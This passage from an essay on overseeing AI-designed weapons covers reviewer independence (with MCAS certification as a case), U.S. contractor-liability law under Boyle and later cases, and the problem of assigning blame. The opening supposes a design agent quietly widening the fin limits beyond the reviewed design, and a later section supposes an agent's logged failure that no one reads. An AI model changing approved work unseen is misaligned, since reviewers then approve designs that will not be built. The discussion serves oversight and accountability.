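A design agent could make a similar change to a missile overnight. Suppose it lets the fins move four times as far because the missile then turns better, but the safety board's package still describes the old limit. Every reviewer could then approve, in good faith, a design that will not be built. A simple program could help prevent this by comparing the reviewed design with the current one and flagging every changed limit.

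### Three reviewers with the same evidence

Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches 70 percent of the errors in a design. Each has a 30 percent chance of missing a given error, so the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

Together they miss 2.7 percent. Now suppose that one error in five is in evidence that all three rely on, such as an outdated safety assessment, and that none of them can see through it. They miss all of these errors and 2.7 percent of the rest:

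$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.22$$

They now miss about 22 percent, roughly eight times as many as before. The formula is the same as for the Yemeni cell's AI reviewer, but here the shared mistakes come from the documents instead of the reviewers' training.

| Who reviews the design | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, no errors hidden in shared evidence | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers, one error in five hidden | 22.2% |
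| Ten reviewers, one error in five hidden | 20.0% |
| Three better reviewers, who each catch 90% of the visible errors | 20.1% |
| Three original reviewers, one of whom has independent data | 8.2% |

Adding seven people to the three reviewers, or replacing the three with better ones, barely helps. Giving one reviewer separate data helps much more, because that person then has a 70 percent chance of catching each hidden error.

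Good reviewers sometimes notice that a document is out of date, so the example is too pessimistic about hidden errors. If each of the three reviewers had a 10 percent chance of spotting a hidden error, together they would miss about 17 percent of all errors instead of 22. But the example is also too optimistic in treating the reviewers as independent, which real reviewers rarely are. If the second reviewer sees that the first has already signed, or if all of them read the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinions, they will tend to miss the same visible errors too.

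### Independent data and the authority to refuse

Based on the table, separate evidence seems a better first use of money than more reviewers. For an AI-designed warhead casing, a safety board could choose which casings to test, run its own drop tests, and use a simulation code that the design agent never used. This costs more than reading the programme's package, so it makes most sense where a failure could kill people.

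The manufacturer also has to stay out of the test. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again, it ran its own simulator tests to see how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests. Similarly, if a contractor's engineers coach the soldiers who try out a new missile, the results will be a less reliable guide to how other soldiers would handle it.

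Reviewers who find a problem need the authority to stop the design. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had formal authority, but Boeing paid them, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the international panel found some faced "undue pressures". The inspector general's later audit concluded that Boeing's structure did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still had trouble handling allegations of undue pressure at Boeing.

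It would help if weapon reviewers' pay and promotion did not depend on the programme's schedule, but the authority to refuse approval is of little use without good information. The FAA could have refused to approve the MAX, and it did reject one of the safety analyses, but it did not understand MCAS well enough to know what else to ask. An official who formally accepts a weapon's remaining risk could be in the same position.

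### Enough time for each design

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours. She can spend 20 hours on each of 2 designs, but only two and a half on each of 16. If the rush reduces each reviewer's catch rate from 70 to 40 percent, three independent reviewers miss

$$0.6^3 = 0.216$$

or about 22 percent of errors. Overloading the reviewers can therefore do about as much damage as the errors hidden in shared evidence. (The effect of the rush is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it for weapon designs.)

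A programme could avoid this by putting forward only as many designs as its reviewers have time to check. AI could save them some time by checking drawings for missing dimensions or listing changes since the last version. Wang et al. reviewed research on AI-assisted design evaluation and found that such help can improve decisions, depending on the task and how people use it.

Using AI to decide what to test is riskier than using it for paperwork. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) summarises studies which found that automatic test generation is often more efficient than manual testing, but that tests designed by experienced engineers find more naturally occurring faults. If the same holds for missiles, the hours AI saves on paperwork would be well spent designing tests.

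### Recording dissent

Boeing engineers had asked about both main problems with MCAS. In December 2015, an employee with delegated FAA authority asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When someone raised faulty sensor data again in June 2016, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. Another engineer asked that month whether repeated activations, which had caused trouble for a test pilot, were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this happened in both crashes.

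These exchanges took place by email. A better system would record such questions in a register that goes to the approving official, and let only someone outside the design team close them, based on a test or analysis. The claim "MCAS shuts down if the sensor fails", for example, is easy to test in a simulator. For an AI-designed weapon, the register could also include questions about the design agent's work, such as why a simulation failed.

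Recording dissent can become a formality, because some reviewers will object to everything to protect themselves, and an official who receives 200 objections may read none of them carefully. Asking each reviewer to name their one or two most serious objections would keep the list useful.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to form a judgment before seeing its answer. Reviewers could each write down their concerns before reading the AI's recommendation or hearing from colleagues, then discuss them as a group. That would keep their first judgments independent and still give them the benefit of discussion that Natali et al. found.

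Weapons programmes could also measure how well their reviewers catch errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting errors to keep people alert, and a safety board could do this with exercise copies of old designs, so that no flawed design reaches a factory. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted flaws, their true catch rate for such flaws would probably be between 56 and 81 percent. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the board would still learn whether its reviewers did worse when they had less time or saw the AI's recommendation first.

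## Who is liable for an approved design: Boyle v. United Technologies

When reviewers miss a flaw in a weapon and someone dies, the victim's family may sue the company that designed it. In the United States, the company can often reply that the government approved the design. The Supreme Court recognised this defence in 1988, in Boyle v. United Technologies. The defence depends on what officials decided and what the company knew, and both can be hard to establish when an AI agent did much of the designing.

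### The escape hatch that opened outwards

On 27 April 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. He claimed that Sikorsky had caused the crash by badly repairing a device in the flight controls, and had also designed the copilot's escape hatch badly. The hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle.

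A jury awarded Boyle's father $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. It found he had not shown that Sikorsky's repair work, rather than the Navy's, was to blame. It also ruled that a "military contractor defense" protected the company from the claim about the hatch. He asked the Supreme Court to reject that defence because Congress had never enacted one.

The Court kept it by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but not for their discretionary decisions. Choosing a military design is such a decision, because officials have to trade safety against performance in combat. If families could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, it would charge the government higher prices to cover the cost, and the government's own protection would be worth much less. Under the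 ruling, state law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the feature in question. Without the third, a company could gain by hiding a risk, since disclosing it might lose the company the contract. In Scalia's example, the defence would not cover the outward-opening hatches of standard helicopters that an official ordered by model number, because the government has no significant interest in that feature. The Court sent the case back because the appeals judges might have weighed the evidence themselves, which was the jury's job.

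Justice William Brennan dissented and would have restored the award. He warned that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer without the expertise to notice a defect. The contractor would escape liability for even an obvious defect, as long as it had missed the defect too. Brennan thought only Congress could create such a broad immunity, which would also have blocked claims for children hurt on the beach if the helicopter had crashed there.

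### Seventy-one pages of approved drawings

A year later, in *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered signatures much like those Brennan had described. Five Navy divers died in 1982 in a flooded chamber on the submarine Grayback. As they drained the water, a partly closed valve let in too little air, and a vacuum formed. The only indicator of the valve's position was a metal tab under the water, where the divers could not see it.

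The Navy had written 339 pages of requirements for converting the submarine, but only about three of them concerned the diving system. General Dynamics turned these into 71 pages of working drawings, and a government employee signed each drawing in a box marked "approved". The Navy never held a formal safety review of the system.

The court decided that the signatures were not enough. A contractor can use the defence only if officials exercised their own judgment about the feature, rather than leaving the design to the contractor and merely accepting the result. General Dynamics therefore had to compensate the families. The trial judge had assigned 80 percent of the fault to the company and 20 percent to the Navy.

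Four judges wanted the full Fifth Circuit to rehear *Gloria Trevino v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989). In a dissent published with the case, Judge Grady Jolly objected that the Supreme Court had chosen the word "approved", which is less demanding than "selected" or "evaluated". He agreed that a rubber stamp is not approval, but proposed a looser test. A design feature would count as approved if the accepted documents showed it with reasonable precision and the officer who accepted them knew that he had the duty and authority to refuse it on safety grounds. Courts could apply this test easily, but a design might still pass if the officer knew his duty and neglected it.

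A later decision, the Fifth Circuit's *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific Company* (2000), gives a better idea of what real approval looks like. A Navy flight instructor had died after his seat harness came undone in a spin and he went through the canopy. Over at least eight years of dealings with the manufacturer, the Navy had tested the harness, criticised it and tested a new version. The court called this kind of review a "continuous back and forth" and ruled for the companies. Their defence required the Navy to have evaluated the harness, but not to have foreseen this particular defect.

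The U.S. Supreme Court returned to Boyle in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A suicide bomber who worked at an American base in Afghanistan had injured a soldier there, and the soldier sued the contractor that was supposed to supervise the bomber. The Court let the suit go ahead by six votes to three. It said that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing that the suit challenges.

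That case was about supervision, not design, but one sentence in it could matter for designers. The majority wrote that Boyle generally gives no protection if the specifications "were silent as to the complained-of defect". In Kerstetter, by contrast, it was enough that the specifications covered the feature. The sentence may only be a loose summary of Boyle, but injured people now have a reason to argue that approval of a fin doesn't cover a weakness in it that nobody discussed.

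### The three conditions applied to an AI-designed fin

Suppose that an AI agent designed the fins of the two-soldier missile. One cracks in the cold, the missile injures a member of its own crew, and the soldier sues the contractor in an American court. Under these decisions, some situations are fairly clear:

| What happened before the accident | Does the contractor have the defence? |
|---|---|
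| The Army specified only weight, range and temperature, and the agent chose the fin | Probably not, because the Army made no decision about the fin |
| An official signed the fin's drawing without examining it | No, under Trevino |
| Army engineers tested the fin, asked for changes and approved the result | Probably, if the company disclosed the dangers it knew |
| The Army approved the fin, and the agent made it thinner afterwards | No, because the missile differs from the approved drawing |
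| A company engineer saw the fin crack in a simulation and told nobody | Probably not, unless the Army already knew |

A contractor without the defence can still win, because the soldier has to prove under state law that the fin was defective and caused the injury.

The soldier might also argue that the missile did not conform to its specifications, since these required it to work at −30 °C. Kerstetter makes that argument difficult, because the court held that a design does not breach its specifications merely by failing to achieve its goal. But a precise temperature limit would give the soldier a better argument than a general demand for a "failsafe" product, which the court did not count as a specification.

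A parts supplier can share the defence, since Kerstetter protected the maker of the harness as well as the maker of the aircraft. But a commercial AI model is closer to the stock helicopter, because the Army approved the fin and made no decision about how the model works. The model supplier's best protection is probably the difficulty of proving that a fault in the model caused the crack, since the contractor's engineers chose the agent's tools and accepted its design.

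### Approving a choice that nobody can explain

An official can probably give valid approval to a fin even if nobody knows why the agent proposed it. The courts have looked at how officials evaluated a feature, not at how the designer thought of it. Human engineers can't always explain their ideas either. If the Army tests fins of three thicknesses and chooses the middle one because it survives the cold at an acceptable weight, the Army has made a judgment about thickness that doesn't depend much on the agent's reasons.

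The defence is harder to apply if the official does not know that the feature exists. In Kerstetter, the defect may have been hidden, but anyone who flew the aircraft could see the buckle and the control stick. A printed fin, by contrast, may have internal channels and ribs that appear only in a computer file. An official who approved the fin's outer shape and total weight has arguably made no decision about the ribs. A contractor that wants to use the defence should point out unusual features and ask officials to test them.

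The rubber-stamp rule has the good side effect of giving contractors a financial reason to want a thorough government review. If an official signs whatever design the agent ranks first, a court may later decide that the signature does not protect the contractor from liability.

### A danger in an unread log

Now suppose the agent ran 3,000 simulations. The fin cracked in run 1,812, and the software saved the result, but nobody opened the file. The contractor didn't tell the Army about the crack because none of its employees knew about it.

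Under Kerstetter, a contractor has to disclose only the dangers it actually knows about, not those it should have known about. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so the contractor would probably keep its defence if the danger was recorded only in a log file. Courts do not seem to have decided the question for AI agents, though. The soldier could argue that the agent was doing a job that an engineer used to do, and that an engineer's discovery would have counted as the company's knowledge. If managers suspected a problem and switched off the agent's warnings to avoid learning more, a court might treat that as knowledge too.

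The actual-knowledge rule gives companies an incentive not to read their logs. The Supreme Court added the duty to warn so that companies would not gain by withholding information, but a company does not have to warn about dangers it never found because it left its logs unread. Reading them is not very expensive. If 150 of the 3,000 runs failed and an engineer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 25 hours, and a language model could sort the failures first.

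Boyle's father proposed a stricter rule, under which a contractor that took a substantial part in the design would have to warn of the design's risks and of alternatives it reasonably knew about. The Supreme Court rejected this rule because, Scalia wrote, it would discourage companies from helping with designs by putting them at risk of liability unless they identified every defect. That concern makes sense for a team that considers three fins, but it is weaker for a contractor whose software has already compared thousands, including tougher ones, and could list the best of them with almost no extra work. As the law stands, the contractor does not have to mention the tougher fins to keep its defence.

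The Army can fix most of this in its contracts without waiting for a court. It could require the contractor to examine every failed run and report any that involve a risk to people. Handing over the whole log would be a poor substitute, because the contractor could then claim to have warned the Army of a danger that was buried in the log.

### Records that would settle a dispute

A court that had to apply the three conditions to the fin would need records of the following:

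- **The approved version.** A digital fingerprint of the approved file, along with one for the file the factory used, would show whether the missile matched the design that the Army reviewed.
- **The official's review.** This includes the drawings and test results the official received, the questions she asked and the changes she requested. Requested changes are especially good evidence that she did more than sign.
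- **The search.** Investigators need the scoring rule, the limits on the agent, the model's exact version and the leading rejected designs to find out who decided what.
- **Failures and warnings.** The log should include who opened each failed run and when, and which dangers the contractor reported to the Army.

The records also have to last. General Dynamics got its contracts for the Grayback in 1966 and 1967, and the divers died about 15 years later. According to Jolly's dissent, Xerox won a similar case in 1989 even though it couldn't produce its original specifications, because other documents were good enough. An AI-designed part may have no such substitutes if the contractor deletes the agent's log and no engineer remembers the reasoning.

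Keeping records does not guarantee that a court will see them. In Bareford v. General Dynamics (1992), relatives of sailors killed on the frigate Stark claimed that defects in its Phalanx gun system had let Iraqi missiles through. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case because a trial would have risked exposing military secrets. Records are still worth keeping for weapons that no court will examine, because an official investigator with a security clearance could use them.

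### Soldiers and civilians who sue the government

The injured soldier can't sue the Army. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court barred soldiers from suing the government over injuries that arise from their military service. They can get medical care and disability benefits, but not damages. The soldier may therefore have nobody to sue if Army engineers reviewed the fin carefully, because that review gives the contractor a defence. If the official signed without looking, the soldier can still sue the contractor. This result is odd, but a careful review is still better for soldiers because it makes the injury less likely.

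Designers of nuclear weapons have additional protection. Hencely mentions a statute that shields contractors carrying out an atomic weapons testing programme from certain suits.

Civilians abroad have even fewer options than soldiers. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over wartime combat. In July 1988, a week after the Boyle decision, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because the deaths resulted from combat.

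Hencely has probably weakened the part of that reasoning that protected the companies. The majority said the combat exception doesn't itself apply to contractors, and that any similar protection would cover only conduct that a court can fairly treat as the military's own. The family in the farmhouse could argue that the Army decided to fire the missile but not to give it a weak fin. They would still need an American lawyer, access to technical evidence that may be secret, and a ruling on which country's law applies. Few families in a war zone could manage this. The military sometimes makes condolence payments, but those are voluntary.

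### State responsibility and criminal liability

Under international law, a state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. This is true no matter who designed the weapon, so a government can't avoid responsibility by blaming a contractor or an AI model.

However, there has to be a violation, and not every malfunction is one. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks without feasible precautions. If the crew aimed properly and nobody could have known about the fin, the strike on the farmhouse may have been an accident. The case would be stronger if the Army had test results showing that the fins crack below −20 °C and let soldiers fire near houses in colder weather anyway. A party to Additional Protocol I that never reviewed the new missile would also have broken its duty under Article 36.

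Usually only another state can bring such a claim, and resolving it may take years. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The relatives got more from that settlement than from their own lawsuits.

Criminal liability is even narrower. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them, but a defect such as a cracked fin is not a subordinate's crime. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. A military court could more plausibly convict an officer of dereliction of duty for ignoring a known defect.

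Designers and suppliers can be guilty if they knowingly help commit a crime. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy Karl Weinbacher to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted a technician at the firm who had no influence over the supply. An engineer who lets an agent design an ordinary fin is in a very different position from all three men. But if she falsifies a cold-weather test, prosecutors can charge her with fraud even if the missile never hurts anyone.

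### Does an AI designer create a responsibility gap?

Courts can make a company pay without deciding whether any person deserves blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be no one who deserves blame for what an autonomous weapon does. Suppose a weapon decides on its own to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not have predicted the decision and may have warned the buyer about that. The commander sent the weapon out but did not control what it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks waging war is wrong unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

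The official who approves a fin proposed by a design agent can fairly be responsible for whatever a reasonable test would have shown, even if the agent's reasons remain unknown. As in Sparrow's argument, engineers can't predict which fin the agent will propose, the official did not invent it, and nobody can punish the agent. But Sparrow's commander may learn of the weapon's choice only when the bomb falls, while the official sees the fin months before anyone fires the missile. Engineers can chill it, bend it and reject it. The fin stays as it is, so they don't need to predict what the agent will do next.

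If the official skipped the test, people can trace the blame to that decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we still blame him because he chose to drink and drive. An official who cancels the cold-weather firings to save a month has made a similar choice, and her name is probably on a document recording it.

This reply works only if someone could have foreseen the danger. A fin might pass every reasonable test and then crack because of an effect that metallurgists had never seen. Nobody would deserve blame, but the same could happen with a fin that an engineer drew by hand, and most people would call it an accident. AI makes matters worse if it removes a chance to foresee the flaw. An engineer may start to worry about a thin section as she draws it, whereas an agent can produce the same section without anyone thinking about it.

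Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contribute to a decision, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Suppose one engineer omits low-temperature toughness from the scoring rule because a later test will cover it. Another removes failed simulations from the surrogate's training data. A manager shortens the cold test because the surrogate predicts a wide margin. The official then approves a summary that includes none of this. Each decision looks defensible, and each person relied on the others.

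Courts can divide financial responsibility, as the trial judge did between General Dynamics and the Navy, but that doesn't settle how much blame each of these four people deserves. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Pentagon principle that its personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI capabilities". The principle doesn't specify which person is responsible, and it doesn't cover the two engineers and the manager if they work for the contractor. A programme could reduce the problem by making one engineer responsible for how the steps fit together, and giving her the time to check them and the authority to restore the cold test. She could then fairly take some blame for a gap between the steps.

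### When the signer absorbs the blame

Giving one person responsibility can also make that person a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system over which that person had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation.

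The official who approves an AI-designed missile could end up in the same position. She probably wouldn't pay damages, because American law generally protects federal employees from personal negligence suits over their work. But she could lose her career and reputation, while the people who chose the agent, cut the testing staff or set the deadline keep theirs.

She has more control than a pilot with a few seconds to react, because she can refuse to sign. But she loses most of that control if a new design arrives every week, all her evidence comes from the contractor, and her superiors treat a refusal as obstruction. The rubber-stamp rule helps a little, since a hurried signature can leave the contractor liable, but investigators can still name her.

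It would be fair to blame her for waiving tests without a good reason or ignoring warnings, but much less fair to blame her for a crack that appeared only in run 1,812, which nobody gave her. The approval form could record what evidence she examined, what she asked for and did not get, and how many hours she had, so that responsibility is easier to judge later. Whoever set the deadline could sign the same form.
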